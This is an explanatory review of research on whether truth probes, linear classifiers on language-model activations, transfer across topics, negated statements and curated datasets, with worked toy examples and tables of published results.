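# Do truth probes generalize? Transfer of truth directions across topics, datasets and question answering

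## What a truth probe is and what counts as generalizing

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to separate true text from false. A language model is a program that predicts text piece by piece, like the ones behind chatbots. The probe's only input is the list of numbers that the model computes while processing the text, and its output is a single score, high for true and low for false.

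Researchers build truth probes because language models produce falsehoods that look just like their accurate sentences. If a model's internal activations carry a signal of truth, a probe could flag errors that a reader would miss. But a probe can do very well on one dataset by detecting something that merely accompanies truth there. Researchers therefore test whether it generalizes by applying it, without refitting, to other topics, other kinds of sentence, or answers that the model writes itself. They disagree about how well probes transfer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, argue that a single boundary between true and false may serve many tasks, whereas Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, hold that each task has its own boundary.

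### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors in turn, mixing in information from other tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and each activation has 4,096 numbers, so a sentence of ten tokens produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers. We can picture each activation as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

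Anyone who builds a probe has to choose among these points, and the token is the easier choice. In models of this type, a token's activation can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last position can reflect the whole sentence. For this reason, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses the activation at the closing full stop. So does *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which notes that an activation at the last word may mostly reflect which word it is. When the text is the model's own answer, Azizian and colleagues use the marker that ends the answer or the token just before it.

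The choice of layer is less settled. Marks and Tegmark looked for places where the activation affects the model's verdict. They ran the model on a false statement, swapped in one activation from a matching true statement, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "false" towards "true". Poulis and colleagues instead fit a separate probe at every layer. Liu and colleagues joined the outputs of several attention heads, the components inside a layer that carry information from token to token. Probes trained on the same sentences in the same model can therefore take different vectors as input.

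### Fitting a direction

The name "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They worked on image-recognition networks, trained their classifiers separately from the network, and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points, because they measure the network without changing it. In the same way, researchers build a truth probe by running labelled statements through a frozen model, saving one activation for each, and fitting a classifier to the activations and their labels.

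Usually that classifier is linear, which means that it computes

s(h) = θ · h + b

where h is the activation, θ is a vector of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot product θ · h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A positive score counts as "true" and a negative one as "false".

The vector θ is the truth direction. Moving an activation along θ raises its score, and moving it at right angles to θ leaves the score unchanged. The number b sets the position of the cut-off along θ but doesn't change its angle. The points that score exactly zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary perpendicular to θ, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes.

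Two recipes for θ recur throughout the literature. Logistic regression turns each score into a probability with the function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) and then searches for the θ and b that make the training labels as probable as possible. With label y = 1 for true and y = 0 for false, it minimizes

−Σ [ y log σ(s) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s)) ]

summed over the training examples, often with a penalty on large θ. The mass-mean probe involves no search. It takes the average activation of the true examples, m⁺, subtracts the average activation of the false ones, m⁻, and uses the difference:

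θ = m⁺ − m⁻

The recipes can give different directions on the same data, as Marks and Tegmark explain. Suppose the sentences also vary in something unrelated to truth, such as length, and the direction for length is not at right angles to the direction for truth. Logistic regression then tilts θ away from the length direction, because the tilt separates the training examples more cleanly. The resulting probe classifies well, but θ no longer points along the truth direction. The difference of means still points along the truth direction, but length interferes somewhat with its scores.

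When the test data is of the same kind as the training data, Marks and Tegmark remove that interference by scoring with θᵀC⁻¹h, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class averages. They drop this correction on other kinds of data because C describes only the data it was computed from. A poor transfer score may therefore reflect how the probe was fitted as well as the model.

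### A cue that goes wrong

The mass-mean probe has its own weakness, which is that it picks up any feature whose average differs between true and false examples. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as a possible example. Beijing and China are closely associated, so strong association accompanies truth in sentences such as "The city of Beijing is in China", but accompanies falsehood when "not" is added. A feature that is linked to truth in the training data but not in general is called a spurious cue.

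In a toy example, a model's activations hold just two numbers, (truth, cue). Every true statement in the training data has the activation (1, 3) and every false one has (−1, −3). The mass-mean direction is (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6). Logistic regression would find the same direction, because the two points differ only along it. With b = 0, the score is 2 × truth + 6 × cue, or 20 for true statements and −20 for false ones. The probe classifies all the training data correctly, but the cue supplies 18 of the 20 points.

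Now take test data in which the cue is unrelated to truth, so that four combinations occur equally often:

| Statement | Activation | Score | Verdict at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, cue high | (1, 3) | 20 | "true", right |
| True, cue low | (1, −3) | −16 | "false", wrong |
| False, cue high | (−1, 3) | 16 | "true", wrong |
| False, cue low | (−1, −3) | −20 | "false", right |

Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is 50%, no better than chance. The other common measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen true example scores above a randomly chosen false one. It involves no threshold. Here, the true statement with score 20 scores above both false ones, and the true statement with score −16 scores above −20 but below 16. The true statement therefore scores higher in three of the four pairs, which gives an AUROC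 of 0.75. The small truth component still puts a true statement above a false one whenever their cues are equal, but accuracy at threshold 0 does not detect this.

If the cue is reversed, true statements become (1, −3) with a score of −16, and false ones become (−1, 3) with a score of 16. Every false statement now ranks above every true one, so the AUROC is 0. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe separates the two classes cleanly but with the wrong sign, whereas a probe with no information ranks true and false statements at random and has an AUROC near 0.5. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* describes the same problem in diagnostic tests, where an area below 0.5 can arise because the analyst chose the wrong test direction, and choosing the other direction corrects it. This fix is less useful for a truth probe, because flipping the sign would correct the ranking on the reversed data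 but reverse it on the original data, so a user would have to know in advance which kind of text to expect.

Better training data solves the problem in this toy case. If we pool the original examples with the reversed ones in equal numbers, the true statements average (1, 0), the false ones average (−1, 0), and the mass-mean direction is (2, 0). Every true statement then scores 2 and every false one −2, whatever the cue's value, so the probe is right on all three kinds of data. The model is the same as before, so when a probe fails to transfer, the model may still have a usable general direction that the probe missed because its training set was too narrow. The model may also have no such direction. The toy model has a truth coordinate by construction, but whether real models have one is disputed.

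Accuracy can also collapse when a probe's direction transfers to a new dataset but its threshold does not. Suppose a new dataset keeps the original pattern but has 5 added to every cue, so that true statements sit at (1, 8) and false ones at (−1, 2). The first probe, (2, 6), gives them scores of 50 and 10. The AUROC is 1, but accuracy at threshold 0 is 50% because the probe labels every statement true. Subtracting the new dataset's average activation, (0, 5), fixes this. Marks and Tegmark similarly centre their data and fit no b, while Azizian and colleagues fit b along with θ. Centring on new data requires a batch with roughly as many true examples as false ones, which someone checking a single sentence does not have.

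### Truth of a statement, correctness of an answer

Researchers use "truth" for two different labels. One is statement truth, which is whether a sentence given to the model is true. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false no matter which model processes it. Marks and Tegmark study only this kind of truth. They assign no truth value to "What country is Paris in? France", and they treat deception and obedience to instructions as separate matters. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model writes "Paris is in Egypt", the model has complied, even though the sentence is false.

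Answer correctness is a label for text that the model itself produced. Azizian and colleagues have the model answer a question, use a language model to compare the answer with a reference, and pair the verdict with the activation at the end of the answer. These labels depend on the model under study, since one model will miss questions that another gets right. Models get hard questions wrong more often, so a probe that tracked difficulty, or the model's uncertainty, could predict correctness fairly well without tracking the truth of any sentence.

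Liu and colleagues' examples include questions paired with an answer. The wrong answers are multiple-choice options or false text that OpenAI's GPT models wrote for the purpose. The label applies to the paired answer, which the probed model did not give.

When a probe trained on statement truth is tested on answer correctness, both the data and the meaning of the label change. If the probe fails, the model may have no common truth signal, or the answer-correctness label may not quite measure truth. Statement truth labels are ambiguous too. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that with simple, uncontroversial sentences they cannot tell "true" from "commonly believed", since the two labels coincide on every example.

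### How test data can differ from training data

The claim that a probe "generalizes" means little unless we know what changed between training and testing. Five kinds of change matter most in this literature. Several examples below come from datasets by Marks and Tegmark and by Poulis and colleagues.

| What changes | Training text | Test text |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The city of Paris is in France. | The Spanish word "carne" means "meat". |
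| Sentence form | The city of Paris is in France. | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Task | The city of Paris is in France. | What country is Paris in? France |
| Difficulty | 37 + 15 = 52 | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |
| Who wrote the text | A sentence from a researcher's template | An answer that the model generates |

Improbability can help detect false statements written by a researcher but be of little help with the model's own errors. A researcher may create a false statement by putting a random country after a city, and the model will assign that country a low probability. When the model itself writes a false answer, it uses words to which it assigned a high probability.

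Test data can also differ from training data in several ways at once. Going from sentences about cities to a model's answers on biology changes the topic, the task and the author, so we can't tell from a drop in the score which change caused it. Even careful designs have this problem. Poulis and colleagues vary difficulty, measured by the number of steps needed to check a statement, but they acknowledge that their harder statements are also longer.

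Papers also differ in how they name test settings. Liu and colleagues use "cross-task" when the training data contain no dataset from the test task, and "cross-domain" when they add the other datasets from that task but not the test dataset. They train their "in-domain" probe on every dataset, including the test dataset. Elsewhere, "in-domain" usually describes a probe trained on a single dataset and tested on held-out examples from it, and the following sections use the term that way.

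### Reading a transfer table

Most transfer experiments report their results as a grid, with training sets along one axis and test sets along the other. The toy example gives a small grid in which each row is one probe and each cell is that probe's AUROC on one test set.

| Training set (rows), test set (columns) | Original | Reversed | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Reversed | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
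| Both pooled | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds the in-domain scores. All three are perfect, so they don't distinguish the probes. The other cells measure transfer. The top row shows how the probe trained on the original data scores on each test set, and each column shows how probes from different training sets score on the same test set. Transfer need not be symmetric. The probe trained on the pooled data is perfect on the original data, but the probe trained on the original data scores only 0.75 on the pooled data.

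The fair comparison for a transfer score is the in-domain score on the same test set, which is in the same column in this layout. If a probe scores 0.65 on a dataset where a probe trained on that dataset scores 0.66, it has lost almost nothing in transfer, and the low score reflects the dataset. Averages can also mislead. The probe trained on the original data scores 1 on the original set and 0 on the reversed one, so its mean is 0.5, which looks like guessing but matches neither result.

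It helps to check the axes of a transfer matrix first, because papers lay them out differently. Poulis and colleagues put training sets in the rows, while Marks and Tegmark put them along the horizontal axis and Azizian and colleagues give each one a column. A reader who assumes the same layout in every paper will confuse the training sets with the test sets.

### Comparing directions, and why one would matter

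Researchers also compare truth directions without test data, by measuring the angle between them. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the directions point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point opposite ways. In the toy example, the cosine is −0.8 between the probe from the original data, (2, 6), and the probe from the reversed data, (2, −6). It is about 0.32 between (2, 6) and the pooled direction, (2, 0). Azizian and colleagues call directions "near-orthogonal" when their cosine is below 0.5, meaning any angle wider than 60 degrees.

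Transfer can succeed even when the cosine between two probe directions is low. In the original toy data, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each separates true from false without error because truth and the cue rise and fall together. Transfer depends on how the test data vary along the direction, so angles and transfer scores are best read together.

Someone screening a model's output cannot list in advance every subject and sentence form that will appear. If a single truth direction worked across domains, labels from a few convenient datasets would be enough to build a detector for the rest. If domains had separate directions, each new kind of text would need its own labelled examples and some rule for choosing the right probe, and reliable labels are often scarce where people most want a detector. A shared direction would also suggest that a model represents something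 like truth apart from subject matter, while separate directions would fit a collection of narrower signals, such as a remembered association or confidence in a sum. Even if one direction worked everywhere, the model might not use it to produce its output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that a successful probe shows a correlation between activations and a property, and that finding out whether the model uses the property requires intervening on the activations.

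## Simple statements on six topics, and the same statements negated

The simplest test of transfer changes the topic and keeps the sentence form. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) ran such a test in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, using two small open models from Meta, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b. They could not find a dataset of plainly true and false sentences divided by topic, so they built one.

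### Testing on a topic the probe has never seen

For five of their six topics, Azaria and Mitchell started from a table of facts. They used the row for hydrogen to write the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and a value from another row to write the false one, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the sixth topic, ChatGPT wrote well-known scientific facts and then the opposite of each. Two people checked the sentences, and the researchers dropped 48 that either checker questioned.

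They ran each statement through a model, saved the final word's activation at one of five layers, and trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to classify the activations. This network can learn a curved boundary between true and false statements, so unlike a linear probe, it has no single truth direction.

Azaria and Mitchell trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, holding out each topic in turn. This leave-one-out test stops a probe from succeeding by learning facts or phrases that occur in only one topic. The table gives the accuracy at each model's best layer.

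| Held-out topic | Statements | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | LLaMA2-7b, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 81% | 92% |
| Inventions | 876 | 73% | 89% |
| Chemical elements | 930 | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 1,008 | 61% | 78% |
| Companies | 1,200 | 81% | 87% |
| Scientific facts | 612 | 68% | 83% |
| Average | | 71% | 83% |

Other methods did little better than guessing. The same kind of network averaged 54% when it used sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model, in place of the activations. This rough check suggests that the wording contains few cues that carry over from one topic to the next. OPT-6.7b also averaged 54% when given a few labelled examples and asked whether a statement was true.

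The averages in the table are somewhat inflated because Azaria and Mitchell chose the best layer using the test results. At the last layer, the averages were 64% and 71%. They suggest that accuracy varied between topics because the models' training text included more about cities and companies than about elements and animals. The variation is hard to interpret, though, because Azaria and Mitchell deliberately left out any classifier trained on the test topic. Without an in-domain score, we can't tell whether elements are hard for every probe or only for a transferred one.

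They also tested the classifier on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. Accuracy at the best layer was only 64%, and the classifier labelled about 70% of the sentences true, although just under half were. The threshold caused some of the errors. When the researchers chose a new one using 30% of these sentences, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

### Adding the word "not"

Almost every sentence in the six-topic dataset is affirmative. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) tested whether the probes also work on negated versions of the same sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers, and added a seventh dataset of 10,000 statements about capital cities. Their probes scored between 69% and 97% on held-out affirmative topics, so the original finding also held in a larger model.

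They then negated statements about science and about companies. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. They trained the first set of probes only on affirmative statements about other topics. For the second set, they added the affirmative originals and negated statements from the other negated topic.

| Test set | Negated statements in training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
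|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | None | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Negated facts | None | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Negated facts | Companies | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies | None | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated companies | None | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Negated companies | Facts | 60% | 63% | 57% |

Five of the six scores for probes tested on negated statements without being trained on any are below 50%, which a badly placed threshold alone could not cause. On a balanced dataset, a probe that consistently ranks true statements above false ones gets at least half of them right wherever its threshold sits, so these probes must have ranked some negated statements the wrong way round. They did not simply ignore "not" either. A probe that did would be right on a negated statement whenever it was wrong on the original, and would score about 19% on negated facts at layer 52. The actual score was 37%, between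 that and the 50% expected from guessing.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes were probably not finding a representation of truth. They thought the probes had learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". A probe that detected any of these features would do well on the original data. More data can rule out some of them, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubted that it could rule out all of them, because researchers can only label sentences whose truth value they are sure of.

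A probe for "true and contains no negation" would call every negated statement false and score about 50%, so it does not explain Levinstein and Herrmann's 37%. Their second set of probes was a weak test of whether negated training data helps. The probes tested on negated facts were trained on 550 negated statements and more than 16,000 affirmative ones, so about 3% of their training statements were negated. Levinstein and Herrmann expected that training on more negated examples would probably give better probes.

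A method that uses no truth labels was no more successful. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes a statement and its negation and searches for a probe that gives them very different probabilities that add up to one. A probe that detects truth meets these conditions, but so does a probe that only detects "not". On LLaMA 30b, CCS scored between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, its average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, whether or not the sentences were true.

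### Two directions in place of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation for the failure. They used subsets of four of Azaria and Mitchell's topics, added Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and Spanish words, and paired all of them with negated versions. Their main model was LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, and they took the activation at the last token in layer 12, where true and false statements separated most clearly.

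They approximate the activation of each statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation of the dataset that the statement comes from. The number τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive truth direction. Four sentences about Paris show how the terms combine:

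| Statement | τ | p | τp | Position relative to μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| The city of Paris is in Australia. | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P |

The product τp is +1 exactly when the sentence would be true with any "not" removed. Position along t_P therefore depends on whether Paris belongs to the named country, regardless of whether the sentence affirms or denies it. A cue such as how closely the two names are associated would vary in the same way.

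Bürger and colleagues fit t_G and t_P by least squares, which means that they choose the two vectors that minimize the total squared distance between the real activations and the approximations. When the four combinations of truth and polarity are equally common, the solution is simple. Let d_A be half the difference between the average true and the average false activation among affirmative statements, and let d_N be the same quantity for negated statements. Then

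t_G = (d_A + d_N) / 2 and t_P = (d_A − d_N) / 2

Any two vectors can be rewritten as a sum and a difference in this way, so the fit would produce a t_G and a t_P even if the model had two unrelated truth signals, one for each polarity. The case for a general truth direction therefore depends on how well t_G works on statements not used in the fit.

### When transfer to negated statements succeeds, fails or reverses

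The formula predicts how a mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements will treat negated ones. The probe's direction is

θ = (μ + t_G + t_P) − (μ − t_G − t_P) = 2(t_G + t_P)

Negated statements separate along a different line, since the average true one minus the average false one is 2(t_G − t_P). The probe's score for the average true negated statement therefore exceeds its score for the average false one by

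2(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The cross terms cancel, so the result depends only on which of t_G and t_P is longer, not on the angle between them. If t_G is longer, the probe ranks negated statements correctly on average. If they are equally long, the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the ranking reverses.

The toy example in the introduction has this structure, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 3). The formula gives a gap of 4(1 − 9) = −32, which matches the difference between the scores of true statements (−16) and false ones (16) in the reversed data.

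To turn gaps into AUROCs, suppose that t_G and t_P are at right angles and that activations scatter around their averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The next table compares a mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements with one trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements from centred datasets. t_P cancels out in the balanced mixture, so θ = 2t_G.

| Length of t_G | Length of t_P | Affirmative probe, affirmative test | Affirmative probe, negated test | Balanced probe, either test |
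|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | above 0.99 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 2 | 2 | above 0.99 | 0.50 | above 0.99 |
| 1 | 2 | above 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The affirmative probe scores equally well on affirmative statements in all three cases, so we can't use an in-domain score to predict how it will do on negated ones. The last row also shows that a probe that works on both polarities can be less accurate on one of them. The balanced probe doesn't use the useful part of t_P, so it scores lower on affirmative statements than the specialized probe. Bürger and colleagues saw something similar in Gemma-7B, a small Google model, where they judged that a classifier using both t_G and t_P could be much more accurate than one using t_G alone.

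The mass-mean direction also depends on the share of negated statements in the training set. If a fraction f are negated, the direction is proportional to t_G + (1 − 2f) t_P. In Levinstein and Herrmann's second test on negated facts, f was about 3.3%, which gives t_P a coefficient of about 0.93. The formula does not strictly apply to their classifier, which was a neural network, and they did not measure t_G or t_P in LLaMA 30b. Still, it shows why a few hundred negated sentences might do little to correct a probe trained mostly on affirmative ones.

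### How far the general direction transfers

Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions on all topics but one and tested them on the remaining topic. Along t_G, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as expected from the formula. A direction fitted only to affirmative statements about cities transferred to affirmative statements about scientific facts but not to negated statements.

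The paper also introduces a classifier built from t_G, called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). Affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds, so TTPD learns t_G, then a separate direction that distinguishes negated from affirmative statements, and fits a logistic regression to the two resulting scores. Its average accuracy on held-out topics was 93.9%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary logistic regression, 92.2% for a mass-mean probe with a fitted threshold, and 84.8% for CCS. All four methods were trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. Because logistic regression and the mass-mean probe did about as well as TTPD, the balanced training data seems to have mattered more than the new method.

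TTPD had a clearer advantage on sentence forms that were missing from the training data. The first version of *Truth is Universal*, from July 2024, gives average accuracies of 75.1% for TTPD, 70.2% for logistic regression and 69.7% for CCS on statements joined by "and" or "or". These scores are well below those on new topics. TTPD's accuracy fell by only a few percentage points on German translations. On two datasets of number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", TTPD scored 98% and 99%, while logistic regression averaged 90% and 92% and varied widely between training runs.

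The number comparisons are also good evidence that t_G is more than an average of two separate truth signals, though they are only one narrow kind of sentence. In LLaMA3-8B, true and false comparisons separate along t_G but not along t_P. Two signals, one for affirmative and one for negated sentences, would not obviously produce this pattern, and Bürger and colleagues give it as their reason for describing the model with t_G and t_P.

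In their error analysis, transfer failed in two ways. In the cities data, t_G ranked every true statement above every false one, but the threshold did not transfer, and all of the roughly 200 misclassified statements were false. With statements about where inventors lived, t_G itself separated true from false poorly.

In a further test, Bürger and colleagues removed t_G and t_P from the training activations and fitted a new direction to the remainder. The new direction still separated true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. A model's activations can evidently contain topic-specific features that correlate with truth alongside a more general one, and training a probe on a single topic does not favor the general one. This is why they used equal numbers of statements from each topic.

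They repeated the analysis on five other models, ranging from Mistral-7B to Gemma-2-27B, and found a similar pair of directions in each. They claim only that the truth-related part of the activations has at least two dimensions, since other kinds of sentence could reveal more. They did not test whether changing an activation along t_G or t_P changes what the model writes.

### Later qualifications

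All of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and none used a model with more than 33 billion parameters. Later work suggests that the failure on negated statements depends heavily on the model and the layer. Bao and colleagues argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that more capable models represent truth more consistently under negation. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe ranks negated statements in reverse in early layers but transfers successfully in the middle ones, possibly because t_G becomes stronger than t_P with depth. Levinstein and Herrmann probed only layers 52, 56 and 60 of LLaMA 30b's 60, so their scores may not describe the middle of the network.

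Transfer across the six topics has proved weaker evidence that a probe will work on a model's own text. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained on the original dataset, did not generalize well to statements that language models had generated from two question sets, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Azaria and Mitchell's own test on 245 sentences had suggested the same. Training a probe on a balance of affirmative and negated statements would not necessarily help, because negation is only one of the ways a model's answers differ from statements built from a table.

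## Cities, numbers and translations: transfer between curated statement sets

Azaria and Mitchell changed the topic of their test sentences but not the form, and Levinstein and Herrmann mostly added the word "not". Marks and Tegmark tested transfer across larger changes, such as from sentences comparing two numbers to sentences about the meanings of Spanish words. They considered some of the earlier test sentences confusing, so they wrote simple ones about facts that a model had very probably learned. They trained probes on Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

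### The statement sets

Eight of the sets follow a fixed template. The last three in the table come from earlier work and are less tidy.

| Set | Example | Label | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. | False | 1,496 |
| Negated cities | The city of Baghdad is not in China. | True | 1,496 |
| Translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | False | 354 |
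| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | True | 354 |
| Larger than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | False | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. | True | 1,980 |
| "And" pairs | It is the case both that the city of Paris is in France and that the city of Baghdad is in China. | False | 1,500 |
| "Or" pairs | It is the case either that the city of Paris is in France or that the city of Baghdad is in China. | True | 1,500 |
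| Companies | ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg. | True | 1,200 |
| Common claims | Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable. | True | 4,450 |
| CounterFact | The official religion of Malacca sultanate is Christianity. | False | 31,960 |

Marks and Tegmark tried to remove easy cues from their statements. Each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one, and they drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true sentences. Otherwise a probe could have scored well by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and deleted words with several reasonable meanings. In the set of statements joined by "and", each half is true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the whole sentence is true half the time.

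The number sets use the words from "fifty-one" to "ninety-nine", excluding multiples of ten. These 45 numbers form 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs, which is the size of each set. "Larger than" and "smaller than" therefore contain the same pairs with opposite labels.

The untidy sets are harder to label. Common claims, for example, consists of sentences that a version of GPT-3 wrote and people judged, and one of the statements labeled false is "Contrary to popular belief, the platypuses are not venomous". Marks and Tegmark used these three untidy sets only for testing.

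Another dataset, used as a control, contains 10,000 texts with no truth labels. LLaMA-13B, an older Meta model, wrote passages of up to 100 tokens, and the last token was either the model's most probable choice or its 100th most probable. One passage is the start of a market report on knitted sweaters and ends on a likely word. A probe trained on this set learns to separate probable text from improbable text. If it also separated true statements from false ones as well as a truth probe does, the "truth direction" might only be a direction for probability.

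In some of the sets, LLaMA-2-70B tends to assign higher probability to false statements than to true ones. For example, its most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the sentence false. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability the model assigns to it is 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations, but −0.63 for negated cities and −0.89 for negated translations.

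### Directions that line up and directions that don't

Before training any probes, Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points vary most and doesn't use the truth labels. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements from the templated sets still fell into separate groups along the top two directions.

Whether true and false statements separate along the same direction in two sets depends on the model and the layer. In the 7B model, the number comparisons cluster by surface features such as the presence of the token "eighty". In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate along opposite directions, and in the 70B model along the same one. Cities and negated cities show a similar progression across the layers of the 13B model, separating along opposite directions at layer 6, roughly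 perpendicular ones at layer 11, and the same one by layer 15.

Marks and Tegmark gave three possible explanations in the first version of their paper, from October 2023. The model might have no truth direction, only directions for narrower things such as the association between a city and its country. It might have a separate truth direction for each kind of statement. Or it might have a general truth direction alongside other features that correlate positively with truth in one set and negatively in another. They favoured the last explanation, which they called "misalignment from correlational inconsistency".

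The explanation has the same structure as Bürger and colleagues' later model of negation. A feature f⁺ that correlates with truth in both sets corresponds to t_G, and a feature f⁻ that correlates with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other corresponds to t_P. True and false statements separate along nearly the same direction in both sets if f⁺ is much stronger, along opposite directions if f⁻ is much stronger, and along roughly perpendicular directions if the two features are about equally strong.

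Training on a set together with its opposite should therefore help, because f⁻ cancels in the pooled mass-mean direction, just as t_P does when affirmative and negated statements are balanced. This only works if the correlation between f⁻ and truth reverses between the two sets. A cue that correlates with truth in the same direction in both sets survives, so pooling can remove only the cues that the opposite set was designed to flip.

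### Which probes carried over

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on cities, on cities with negated cities, on "larger than", on "larger than" with "smaller than", and on the control set. They used logistic regression, mass-mean probes and CCS. CCS needs no labels, but it needs pairs of statements with opposite truth values, so they ran it only on the paired sets. They then tested every probe on every set with truth labels. For comparison, they fitted a logistic regression on each test set, an in-domain reference that Azaria and Mitchell's experiment lacked.

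The most striking transfer is from number comparisons to Spanish translations. With each of the three methods, a probe trained on both number sets scored above 95% on the translations in the 13B and 70B models, even though the training and test sentences have almost nothing in common except that each is true or false. In the first version of the paper, the probes scored at least 92% on LLaMA-13B.

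Training on a set together with its opposite raised average accuracy for both cities and number comparisons. When Marks and Tegmark added negated cities to cities, most of the gain came from negated translations, so the probe may have learned something fairly narrow about how to handle "not". Adding "smaller than" to "larger than" also helped, even though none of the other test sets compares numbers. This may be because a probe trained on "larger than" alone gives a lot of weight to which number is larger. That feature is meaningless in a sentence about Spanish, so it would only add noise to the score there, and training on both sets would remove that noise.

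Transfer was better on average in the larger models, but not for every pair of sets, as the figures below show. The mass-mean probe trained on cities and negated cities did poorly in the 70B model, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

Probes trained on the control set did well on translations, where probable sentences are mostly true, and worse than chance on sets where probable sentences are mostly false. This is good evidence that the truth probes use something other than probability. The number comparisons also support this conclusion. According to the first version, probability is roughly uncorrelated with truth in those sets, so training on them would do little to make a probe track probability.

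Marks and Tegmark also showed the models a few labelled statements and asked them to judge whether a new one was true. The models did surprisingly badly, and Marks and Tegmark took this to mean that features other than truth influence what a model writes.

### A floor from wording alone

A probe's score is easier to interpret next to a score obtained without the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, computed such scores for four well-known probing studies, including this one. For the truth sets, Garg trained ordinary classifiers on only the words, word pairs and short runs of letters in each statement. This report calls the best classifier's accuracy the wording-only floor. For a transfer test, Garg trains the classifier on the same sets as the probe and applies it unchanged to the test set.

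Within a single set, most floors are close to the chance level of 0.50. They are 0.46 for cities, 0.53 for companies and 0.65 for translations, though the translations figure is uncertain because the set is small. The number sets have much higher floors, 0.99 for "larger than" and 0.97 for "smaller than". A classifier can learn that sentences containing "larger than ninety" are usually false without comparing the two numbers. We therefore learn almost nothing about the model from a probe that scores 99% on held-out number comparisons.

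Transfer is more informative because wording patterns learned on one set rarely apply to another. Garg compares four of these baselines with the published accuracies of the mass-mean probes.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording-only floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
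| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

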